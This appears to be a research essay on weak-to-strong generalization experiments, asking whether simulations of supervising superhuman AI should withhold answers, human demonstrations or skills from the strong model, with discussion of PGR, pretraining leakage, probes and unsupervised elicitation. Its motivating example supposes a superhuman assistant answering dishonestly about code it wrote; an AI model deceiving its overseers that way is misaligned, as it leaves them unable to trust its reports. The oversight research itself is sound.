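# Withholding answers or withholding skills when simulating the supervision of superhuman AI

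## The experiment and what can be withheld from the strong model

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on the faulty labels of a less capable one, outperforms that weaker model. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Today's capable models, however, learn from vast collections of human writing, which often include the answers to the questions that researchers then test them on, or show people working those answers out. This may matter a great deal, because a system that surpassed people would have to find answers that no human has written down. To imitate that situation, an experimenter has to withhold something from the capable model, but it is not obvious whether that should be the answers, the human examples from which the model learned the skill, or the skill itself.

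### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model produce more of the kind they rate highly. The method needs raters who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's ratings would contain mistakes, and training would reinforce those mistakes.

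Jan Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reduces the problem to answering a yes-or-no question without access to the correct label. Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, gives examples such as whether a statement is true, or whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. While such questions are easy, developers can pay people to answer them. For when the questions become too hard for people, his earlier post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) aims to get a strong model to perform as it would have after training on correct labels, including giving true answers to questions that people cannot answer.

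Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that if researchers tested a supervision method in a field where human experts struggle, they would have no correct answers against which to measure progress. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem with an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a larger model for the superhuman system. They choose tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the larger model during its training.

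The experiment has three rounds of finetuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples. Each round starts from a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text.

1. The researchers finetune a small model on correct labels for some task. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh batch of items, with errors.
2. They finetune a larger model on the weak supervisor's labels. This model is the strong student.
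3. They finetune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues treat as a measure of everything the strong model knows about the task.

Only the weak supervisor and the ceiling model train on correct labels. The ceiling model is there only for comparison, and nobody could build one for a real superhuman system on a task beyond human judgement. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, divides its data into four parts so that no correct label reaches the student by accident. The first part has correct labels and trains the supervisor. The second and third have only the supervisor's labels, and the researchers use them to train the student and decide when to stop training it. They use the fourth, which has correct labels, only to score the finished models. In *Scalable Oversight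 and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh gives the same restriction as the general rule for such experiments: the weaker model, as a proxy for a human, may train on some correct labels from the task, and no other model may.

Burns and colleagues argue that the student can do better than its supervisor, even though training seems to push it to copy the supervisor's errors, because the supervisor only has to elicit an ability the student already has, rather than teach it a new one. They reason that a pretrained model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether code does what a user asked for. EleutherAI expresses the same idea in terms of probability. The labels fit the supervisor's crude rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior towards the truth, and with limited training that prior can outweigh the difference in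 fit. On either account, the outcome depends on what the strong model learned in pretraining, and in particular on salience, which is how readily the model picks out correctness as what the task requires.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for these experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor judges 60% of the test items correctly, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matched the ceiling would score 1. One that reproduced all of its supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes, would score 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

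PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how good any of the models is in absolute terms. It also requires a clear gap between the upper and lower reference scores. Mallen and colleagues, who use a closely related measure, warn that it becomes very noisy when those scores are close, because a small error in either can then change the result greatly. Removing something from the strong model can lower the ceiling as well as the student's score, and a change in PGR reflects both.

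### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues list two ways their setup may differ from the supervision of superhuman systems. The first is that future models, having learned to predict what people say, may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of small ones. The second, which they call pretraining leakage, is the source of the dispute over withholding.

They first describe the leak when setting out their method, where they say that the pretraining data implicitly contains supervision from humans, so the strong models "were directly pretrained to observe strong (human-level) performance". Later they write that many of the test tasks may have appeared in the pretraining data at least indirectly, in questions on online forums or in slight rewordings. They give the example of SciQ, a collection of crowdsourced science questions, and say it is highly likely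 that similar simple science questions appear in some form in the data OpenAI used to pretrain the GPT-4 series.

A superhuman system might get no such help, because its best abilities could be latent, which for Burns and colleagues means that the model acquired them without seeing them demonstrated. They say this could happen through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, or through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. They argue that a model that has read many people answering science questions correctly already treats a correct answer as a likely continuation of the question, so a few imperfect labels are enough to get it to answer that way. With a latent ability, the model has no such examples to draw on, and the same labels might achieve less. Results obtained with leakage would then overstate how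 well such labels work on superhuman systems.

The authors offer this as intuition. They write that latent abilities "may be harder to elicit" and that the difference "could" inflate their results, and they add a conjecture that leakage favours prompting over finetuning. (Few-shot prompting, in which the researcher merely places a handful of solved examples in front of the question, works well on many of the original tasks with the largest models.)

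Leakage inflates PGR when it helps the student close a larger share of the gap. In the earlier example, suppose the ceiling would have been 80% without leakage instead of 90%. If the student had then scored 70%, PGR would have been (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, the same as before, even though the leak raised both scores. If the student had scored 65% without the leak, PGR would have been 0.25, and the published 0.5 would be twice what it should be. So a strong model can learn a lot from human text without inflating PGR, unless the text also made what it learned unusually easy to bring out.

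Features of a test other than leakage can also make a method look better than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) name three in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*: common datasets often contain no feature more salient to the model than truth, they balance true and false examples, and they include only questions with a definite answer. Researchers still try to guard against leakage, however. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report choosing tasks that could not be solved just by memorising pretraining data.

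That precaution deals with memorised answers, but whether it deals with all leakage depends on which of the two descriptions one uses. An experimenter could in principle find and delete leaked answers, such as reworded test questions on a forum. Human-level performance is a much broader category that includes every text in which people exercise the skill, whatever questions they are working on. A side experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that they had the broader category in mind. The task was to predict which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Before the usual finetuning, they trained the strong model to predict the text of the replies and discarded people's recorded preferences, so that in principle no correct label could get through. They still warned of possible leakage, similar in kind to the leakage from pretraining, because humans or stronger models may have written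 some of the replies. The strong model might therefore see demonstrations of good replies even without the labels.

### Judging a product of two four-digit numbers

Multiplication helps show what an experimenter could withhold. Suppose the task is to judge whether a stated product of two four-digit numbers is right. The statement 3,417 × 6,082 = 20,782,194 is true, but changing one digit of the product, to 20,792,194, makes it false. Mallen and colleagues built a dataset of almost this form, with factors of up to 999 and false statements made by overwriting a digit at random.

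Suppose a weak supervisor can check only whether a product's last digit fits (7 × 2 ends in 4, so the product must as well) and whether its size is about right. The false statement above passes both checks, so the supervisor labels it true. A student trained on many such labels could learn either of two rules. The first is to call a statement true when the last digit and the size fit, which agrees with every label the student has seen and gives a PGR of 0. The second, available only to a student that can multiply, is to call a statement true when the product is correct, which agrees with fewer of the labels but brings the student up to the ceiling.

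The phrase "pretraining leakage" can refer to answers, skills or human demonstrations, which are distinct here. An answer is the verdict on one statement, or any text that gives it away, such as an old invoice for 3,417 crates at $6,082 each with the total at the bottom. The skill is the ability to judge products that the model has never seen stated. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, which make about 40.5 million different pairs, and people have had no reason to write down most of their products. A human demonstration is a text in which somebody multiplies, such as a page of worked long multiplication in a school arithmetic book. The book may teach a model everything it needs even if it contains no test items.

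### Four degrees of withholding

An experimenter who wants the strong model's position to resemble that of a superhuman system can go to one of four lengths.

1. Withhold the labels of the test items. The strong student never receives a correct verdict on the statements that will be used to score it. The standard experiment does this, and it also keeps correct labels for the training items away from the student, but it leaves the pretraining data as it was.
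2. Withhold every text that states such products. Before pretraining begins, the experimenter deletes each document that gives the product of two four-digit numbers, in figures or in words. The arithmetic book survives as long as its worked examples use smaller numbers.
3. Withhold every human demonstration of multiplication. Times tables, worked examples and explanations of the method all go, and the model learns to multiply some other way. It might propose products and collect a reward whenever a calculator program confirms one.
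4. Withhold the skill itself. The model loses the demonstrations and gets no substitute for them, or the experimenter lets it learn multiplication and then trains the ability away.

The boundaries between these are less clear than the list suggests. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a study of test questions that end up in training data, distinguishes exact duplicates from semantic ones. An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate may look quite different, but it shares the item's logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Semantic duplicates also include training items that pose a more general problem or supply the insight the test item requires.

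That definition is broad when applied to multiplication. Someone who learns to work out 5,208 × 7,731 by long multiplication can also work out 3,417 × 6,082, so a worked solution of the first would count as a duplicate of the second, and a general lesson in long multiplication would plausibly count as a duplicate of every item in the test. A filter built on exact duplicates would remove little beyond copies of the test itself, while one built on semantic duplicates would remove demonstrations of the method as well as stated answers.

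When the calculator program rewards the model for proposing 20,782,194, the model learns the answer to that item just as it would from a book. An experimenter who withholds both demonstrations and stated answers must therefore train the model on other pairs of numbers and keep the test pairs out of training.

Burns and colleagues do not say how much an experimenter should withhold from the strong model, but they ask for later work to study and mitigate leakage more systematically. They describe latent abilities as learned by routes other than imitation, which fits a model that has the skill but has seen no demonstrations. They also include a small image-classification test along these lines, with a student pretrained without class labels.

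### The dilemma

Suppose an experimenter deletes every text that states a product of two four-digit numbers. The strong model can no longer recall these answers, but its training data still includes pupils' exercises marked by a teacher and forum threads correcting people's arithmetic. From these the model can learn how to multiply. It can also learn that people ask whether a product is right, and what a competent reply looks like. If familiarity with such questions and replies is why a weak supervisor's labels brought out the skill so easily, the deletion doesn't remove it, and the experiment might be just as over-optimistic as before, despite being cleaner.

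If the experimenter instead removes the skill, familiarity no longer makes the task easy, but there is also no existing ability for the labels to elicit. The student must learn multiplication from the labels alone, and these contain the errors of a supervisor that cannot multiply either. The ceiling also falls. If it falls to the supervisor's 60%, the denominator of PGR is zero and PGR is undefined. This experiment would test whether a weak supervisor can teach the strong model a new ability, whereas the original question was whether it could elicit one that the model already had.

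Withholding demonstrations while keeping the skill seems to be a middle option between withholding answers and withholding skills. This requires a model that can multiply but has never seen a person do it, which is close to the position a superhuman system would be in with its best abilities. Models do acquire some skills without human examples. It is less clear that this can be arranged for the skills that matter to supervision, such as judging whether code is safe or a statement is honest, because people write about these constantly. A language model learns the words used to ask the question from that same writing.

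The dilemma in this form is a reconstruction. Burns and colleagues state both halves, the worry about observed human performance and the premise that weak labels elicit what a strong model already knows, but do not set one against the other. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published defence of the second half. It argues that pretraining is essential for a student language model to surpass its supervisor. This claim concerns pretraining as a whole and leaves open which parts of the pretraining data an experimenter could remove before the effect disappears.

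## The case for withholding answers and keeping the skill

On one view, the strong model should lose the answers to the test items but keep everything else it has learned. The argument has four steps.

1. Superhuman systems will work out answers that no person has.
2. A student that remembers an answer is doing something different from one that works it out, so its success is poor evidence about how to supervise such a system.
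3. Weak labels can elicit an ability only if the student already has it.
4. A faithful stand-in for a superhuman system therefore has the ability to find the answers but has never read them.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Burns and colleagues make the step about elicitation, and their remarks on latent abilities come close to the first two steps. Researchers who choose test items that a model can't have memorised act at least partly on the conclusion, but they don't argue that the model has to keep the skill.

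### Answers that no person had written down

In 2023, the idea that AI systems would find answers people lacked was largely a forecast. It has since happened many times in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. A computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. The permanent needs more operations than that. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that it needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, and OpenAI's shows at least about exp((log n)^(5/4)). Any power n^c equals exp(c log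 n), so both bounds eventually outgrow every power of n.

Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's models. As Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the simplest version of this 1859 hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n is close to what one would expect if each integer x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), with an error not much larger than the square root of n.

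These examples are imperfect as yes-or-no questions, however, because people had already guessed the answers. Riemann thought his hypothesis very probable, and VP ≠ VNP was a conjecture long before it was a theorem. A model could have called either statement true by repeating what it had read, although no human had written a proof.

A better example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the number ω such that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω is at most log₂7, or about 2.81. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that, over the following decades, colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω was 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proof of 24 November established that it is exactly 9/4. A model that relied on expert opinion would probably have given the wrong answer.

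These proofs are limited as evidence, because nobody needed a weak supervisor to tell whether they were right. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and software did the remaining checks. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took less than half an hour (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to understand the ideas, but they can trust the result in the meantime.

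A proof checker can also supply correct labels during training, so a developer who wants better proofs has no use for weak labels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". People often cannot definitely test whether a million lines of code are safe to run, or whether an assistant is honest about them. For such questions, the claim that AI systems will work out answers people lack is still an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since a model that can find an unknown proof by reasoning can presumably reason about code as well. There is also some reason to think that supervision matters more where such tests are missing. Aaronson notes that nobody has so far had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate,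 whereas people have had to retract several that came without one.

### Remembering an answer and working one out

Two students both correctly reject the statement 3,417 × 6,082 = 20,792,194, one because it has read an invoice with the right total and the other because it has done the multiplication. They score the same on this item, but training on the weak supervisor's labels had to get the first student to compare the statement with something it had read, and the second to carry out a calculation and go by the result, even though the labels reflect only the last digit and the rough size.

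The difference between remembering and calculating shows in multiplications whose answers have never appeared on an invoice. A student that relies on memory has no remembered answer to compare with, and may well fall back on the supervisor's two checks. A superhuman system would be useful mainly for such new problems, but a method that fails on all of them could still get a high score if the score mixes remembered and calculated answers.

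This also affects which training methods look good. Burns and colleagues' most successful method on language tasks is an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term should help a student that calculated its prediction, but it should help at least as much if the student got the prediction from a forum thread it read in pretraining. On items that the student may have read, nobody can tell from the PGR alone which happened. Testing whether the method would work on a superhuman system therefore requires items that the student can answer only by calculation.

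### The prompting experiment

Burns and colleagues found that, on the language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a much weaker supervisor, at the level of GPT-2, typically closed about half of the gap to the strong ceiling. One possible explanation was that the strong model's knowledge was easy to bring out. They examined this with prompting, which doesn't change the model.

They took seven representative tasks from their 22 language datasets and compared finetuning with two kinds of prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only the question, worded to suit the task. In five-shot prompting, it also receives five solved examples. This first comparison used only correct labels.

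For most of the models, both kinds of prompting gave poor accuracy, far below finetuning. Accuracy rose steeply among the larger models, and with the largest, five-shot prompting became competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Burns and colleagues conclude that eliciting the relevant knowledge from very large models is relatively straightforward.

They then replaced the five correct labels in the prompt with labels from a weak supervisor. Accuracy fell, as it does when weak labels replace correct ones in finetuning, and it fell less when the supervisor was stronger. Small students again did poorly. For the largest students, prompting with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as ordinary finetuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both for these students.

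Five examples, some of them possibly wrong, can't teach a model much about science or ethics, so the largest models must have learned nearly everything they needed to do well with so few during pretraining. This is good evidence that the labels elicit something the models already had rather than teach it, but that could be either the ability to work out the answers or a memory of having read them.

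Burns and colleagues recognise the problem. They conjecture that leakage favours prompting over finetuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks that the model predicts are likely to appear in text. A question followed by its answer is a common pattern on the web, and a prompt with five solved examples reproduces it. If the conjecture is right, results from prompting are a worse guide to superhuman systems than results from finetuning. Burns and colleagues propose testing the conjecture in future work.

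In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter went further, suspecting from the zero-shot and five-shot curves that leakage might account for much of the result. If five examples were enough to close most of the gap, the strong model would hardly need finetuning, and the weak supervisor would only be eliciting knowledge the strong model already had.

The experiment is about eliciting knowledge, so it is not in itself a flaw that the model already had it. It would be a flaw only if the knowledge consists of remembered answers, or if human text made it unusually easy to elicit. The curves do not show whether either is the case, because they do not compare items the model had read with items it had not.

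Research on ordinary prompting with correct labels offers some indirect evidence. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Li and Flanigan, which found that language models do surprisingly well on tasks whose datasets came out before the models' training data was created. It also describes work that found a very strong correlation between performance and memorisation when adding solved examples to a prompt improves on zero-shot prompting. This fits the conjecture, but the correlation may have other causes, and the finding concerns only prompting, whereas the conjecture is about how much more prompting gains than finetuning.

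A controlled experiment could separate the two. *Data Contamination* (2022) describes a suitable design. The researchers mix labelled test examples into the pretraining text of a small language model and keep other test examples out. They compare the model's accuracy on seen and unseen examples before finetuning to measure memorisation, and again after finetuning to measure how far the model exploits what it memorised. Testing the conjecture would require a model large enough to respond to five-shot prompts, with prompting as an extra condition and weak labels in place of correct ones. If the conjecture is right, the advantage of seen over unseen examples should be larger under prompting. The original experiments used BERT-family models and at most 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the paper warns that some of its results may not hold for larger models.

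### Evidence that the student already has the ability

Two further experiments by Burns and colleagues support the idea that weak labels draw out skills the student already has more than they teach new ones. In one, they counted how often students agreed with their supervisors. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although training pushed all of them to copy the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. If a student had been learning the task from the labels alone, nothing would have steered it toward the correct answers where the labels were wrong.

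The other experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy across a subset of the language tasks, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When the researchers finetuned the model on weak labels before fitting a probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct distinction easier to read from the model's activity, even though many of those labels were wrong. This is hard to explain unless the model already represented the distinction to some extent.

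Both experiments used tasks whose answers may have appeared in the pretraining data, so the student's grasp of them may still have been partly memory. Theoretical work avoids this problem because a mathematical model of a student need not contain any stored answers. In the model that Yao and colleagues analyse, the task and the student's current understanding of it are both directions in a space with very many dimensions. Each training item is a new random point, so the student cannot have memorised it. Pretraining only turns the student's direction part of the way towards the correct one.

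Suppose r is the distance between the student's direction and the correct one. Yao and colleagues prove that, near the correct direction, training on weak labels exerts a net pull of at least μr² − φr towards it. The constant μ reflects how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. This bound is positive when r is greater than φ/μ, so a student that starts near enough to the correct direction keeps improving until it is about φ/μ away, after which the supervisor's bias may stop it. The student can end up much closer to the correct direction than the supervisor is. If the student starts in a random direction, this result doesn't apply, and under the same assumptions the student fails to learn even from correct labels.

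In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) reach a compatible result for two-layer neural networks. They prove that a pretrained student can learn a task efficiently from a weaker specialist by drawing on what it already knows, and that it keeps its general capabilities.

The case for withholding answers requires a student that has something like the skill, has never seen the test items and still surpasses its supervisor, and these results come close to that. They are also very simplified. Yao and colleagues assume a kind of task that a model cannot learn from scratch with the available data, so the need for pretraining is partly built in. They acknowledge theoretical work in which weak-to-strong generalization occurs without pretraining. The theory also represents the skill as a direction in space, which has no equivalent of a worked example or a school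 arithmetic book. It therefore supports keeping the skill but does not address how the student should have acquired it.

### The objection from breadth of recall

The weakest part of the argument may be its assumption that a superhuman system works out its answers rather than remembering them. Language models exceed any individual person in large part because they have read so much more. If superhuman performance consists largely of remembering the right theorem or bug report from among billions of documents, then a student that remembers things is a reasonable stand-in, and interfering with its memory makes the experiment less realistic.

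Mathematicians have offered some support for this. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, a blog post on AI in mathematical research, reports that when a model produces an argument that looks clever, it often turns out to have precedents, so one could still hold, if only just, that the models were combining existing knowledge. In August 2026 the mathematician Gowers discussed ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He thought the results extraordinarily impressive, but observed that language models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples rather than proofs. One of the ten results was the first example of a non-sofic group, which settled a leading question in group theory. Gowers noted that the literature already contained several possible ways to construct one, according to The Next Web's *The AI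 maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

The November proofs have made part of this argument out of date. Models proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which are both general statements. For VP ≠ VNP, they did not even use Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that people had built to attack a closely related question. But Aaronson points out that both proofs go through a difficult step that compresses the problem and then finish with diagonalization, a very old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Models evidently still rely partly on pieces they remember.

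But a student can remember the pieces of an answer without remembering the answer. The blog post *it's in the literature* describes how Thomas Royen, a retired statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, a famous unsolved problem, by combining a couple of formulas that were quite standard in his field. Both formulas were in print before anyone had the proof. The post suggests that this may help explain what language models are doing in mathematics. If so, an experimenter can recreate Royen's situation by deleting the solution and leaving the formulas. The student could then recall the formulas but would have to connect them itself.

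The multiplication task works the same way. A student that remembers 3,400 × 6,082 = 20,678,800 and 17 × 6,082 = 103,394 can add the two to get 3,417 × 6,082 = 20,782,194 without having read that product. This is a skill by the definition used here, since the student can do the same for other products it has not seen. Defenders of withholding answers can therefore accept that superhuman systems will rely heavily on memory, as long as no single document contains the answer researchers score the student on.

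Some answers have been written down but are still unknown to the supervisor, such as a drug interaction described in one obscure case report. A superhuman assistant might recall thousands of these, and a student with leaked answers is a fair model of it in such cases. The best reply is that such questions aren't what makes supervision hard. Given time, people could look for the report, or ask the assistant to name it, and check the claim against it to get a correct label. When no document contains the answer, developers would have to rely on whatever weak labels can elicit.

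An experimenter who withholds answers must decide how much inference a student has to do before it counts as working something out, and the argument for withholding answers gives no rule for this. If the experimenter deletes 3,417 × 6,082 but leaves a document that gives 6,082 × 3,417, any student that knows that the order of the factors doesn't matter can still get the answer from it. Adding two remembered products takes somewhat more inference, and long multiplication takes more again. Models can sometimes infer a deleted fact from others that remain. On this view, that is acceptable when the inference is difficult, because the experiment should test difficult inference, but when the inference is trivial, the student has in effect read the answer.

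## The case that withholding answers is not enough

A student denied every stated product of two four-digit numbers can still follow the multiplication method in a school arithmetic book. According to the objection, this makes the student a poor stand-in for a superhuman system. Human text explains how to do ordinary tasks and what counts as doing them well, but it may explain neither for a task beyond human ability. For example, nobody has explained how to find a hidden danger in a million lines of code that no person can follow, and there are no reliable human verdicts on such programs to learn from.

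The objection grows out of the remarks by Burns and colleagues on pretraining leakage, but this fuller version is a reconstruction.

### Learning the method from human text

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that most affect a model's answer to a given question. Measuring a document's effect exactly would mean retraining the model without it and comparing the results, which takes far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how much more or less likely the model's answer would become if the document were removed. They applied these to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents.

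Half of their 80 questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of these questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The other half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line. For these, the answer almost never appeared among the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the sample. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers, and code and mathematics that showed how to calculate a slope ranked near the top.

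If multiplication works the same way, deleting the answers would leave the influential documents in place. The study covers only school-level tasks and a small part of the pretraining data, but it is good evidence that the method remains in the data when the answers are withheld.

However, the method can raise the ceiling along with the student's score, so it makes PGR misleading only if human text has made the skill unusually easy to bring out.

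### Knowing what counts as a good answer

A model can sort statements about products of numbers in many ways, such as by whether they are correct, whether the numbers look round, or whether they resemble a textbook. The supervisor's labels have to indicate which of these is intended. Training on marked exercises and forum corrections makes correctness easier for a student model to learn, so the student may need only a hint that correctness is the intended criterion, which even a poor supervisor can give.

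Burns and colleagues' side experiment on chatbot replies provides some evidence for this. They expected weak labels to work better if the task was more salient to the student, and extra training on the text of the replies raised PGR by roughly 10–20%. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so a change in the ceiling doesn't explain the increase.

They present this as a promising technique, but it also supports the objection. The student received no answers, only text of the kind the task was about, and the weak labels then recovered more of the gap. It is less clear that demonstrations of good work caused the improvement, because the replies included ones that people had ranked worst. General familiarity with chatbot conversations may have been enough.

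### Internal Coherence Maximization

If correctness is salient enough, a model might not need a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) that finetunes a pretrained model on labels it has generated itself. ICM searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

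P(D) is mutual predictability. For each item, the model is given all the other items with their labels and assigns a probability to this item's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is highest when the model can predict each label from the rest. I(D) is the number of inconsistencies, meaning pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could end up labeling every statement true, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another.

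Take four statements about products:

- A: 3,417 × 6,082 = 20,782,194
- B: 3,417 × 6,082 = 20,792,194
- C: 5,208 × 7,731 = 40,263,048
- D: 5,208 × 7,731 = 40,273,048

A and C are correct. The logical rule is that two different products of the same numbers can't both be right, so any labelling that calls both A and B true is inconsistent. Calling only A and D true obeys the rule but follows no obvious principle, so a model that can multiply would predict it poorly. Calling only A and C true scores better, because the model can predict each label well from the other three. The reverse, with only B and D true, also follows a principle, but people rarely call correct answers false and wrong ones true, so a model trained on human text should give it a lower probability. The score therefore depends on both the model's ability to multiply and what it has learned about how people use the word "true".

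There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, usually eight, and resolves any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another item, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
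4. It keeps the new set of labels if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the set with probability exp(Δ/T).

T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. ICM often accepts a worse set early on, which helps it escape a bad start, but it seldom accepts one later. ICM can also correct old labels. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong in a test on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately.

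### Results without a supervisor

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks. The task in GSM8K-verification is to judge whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems are correct, and the researchers had language models write several new solutions for it. The task in TruthfulQA is to judge proposed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it is to say which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used pretrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the others.

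| Benchmark | Zero-shot prompting | Finetuning on ICM's labels | Finetuning on the benchmark's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

On the first two, a model with no external labels came within about one percentage point of the same model trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, it did better than a model trained on human judgments, but those judgments came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four.

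Of the three, GSM8K matters most to the objection. Language models had newly written the solutions, so the pretraining data is very unlikely to have contained judgments of whether they were correct. The experimenters had therefore withheld the answers in the narrow sense, but the model still needed no supervisor to tell it which solutions were good. If nearly the whole gap closes without a supervisor, a high PGR on such a task is little evidence that a weak supervisor could bring out an ability that was harder to reach.

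To test whether the model simply tolerates noisy labels, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random, and these worked substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of correctness better, even where the labels are wrong.

Later work weakens the case for ICM as an algorithm but strengthens the case for salience. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but they recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. The researchers suggest that examples make the concept behind the task, and the expected format, more salient. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label did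 almost as well as several with correct ones. On GSM8K, correct labels did help, reaching about 68% compared with about 61% for random ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by feeding the model's predictions back into its prompts and making them logically consistent. They could not reproduce ICM itself on the two datasets they tried, Alpaca and the author-gender task. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA revealed some of the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These are all wrong, and the rule required them to have the same label because their correct labels were the same. A model that could rule out one of them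 could therefore label the others correctly without judging them separately. This makes the TruthfulQA result weaker than it looks, but the GSM8K rule does not have this flaw, and simpler methods come close to correct labels there too.

These results hold only for small training sets. With about 30,000 correct labels instead of about 2,000, finetuning improved by around 10 percentage points, and the unsupervised methods mostly did not match it. Shrivastava and colleagues think the models learned something new in the larger runs. Correct labels evidently matter when a model has something to learn, and the objection concerns only how easily a model shows what it already knows.

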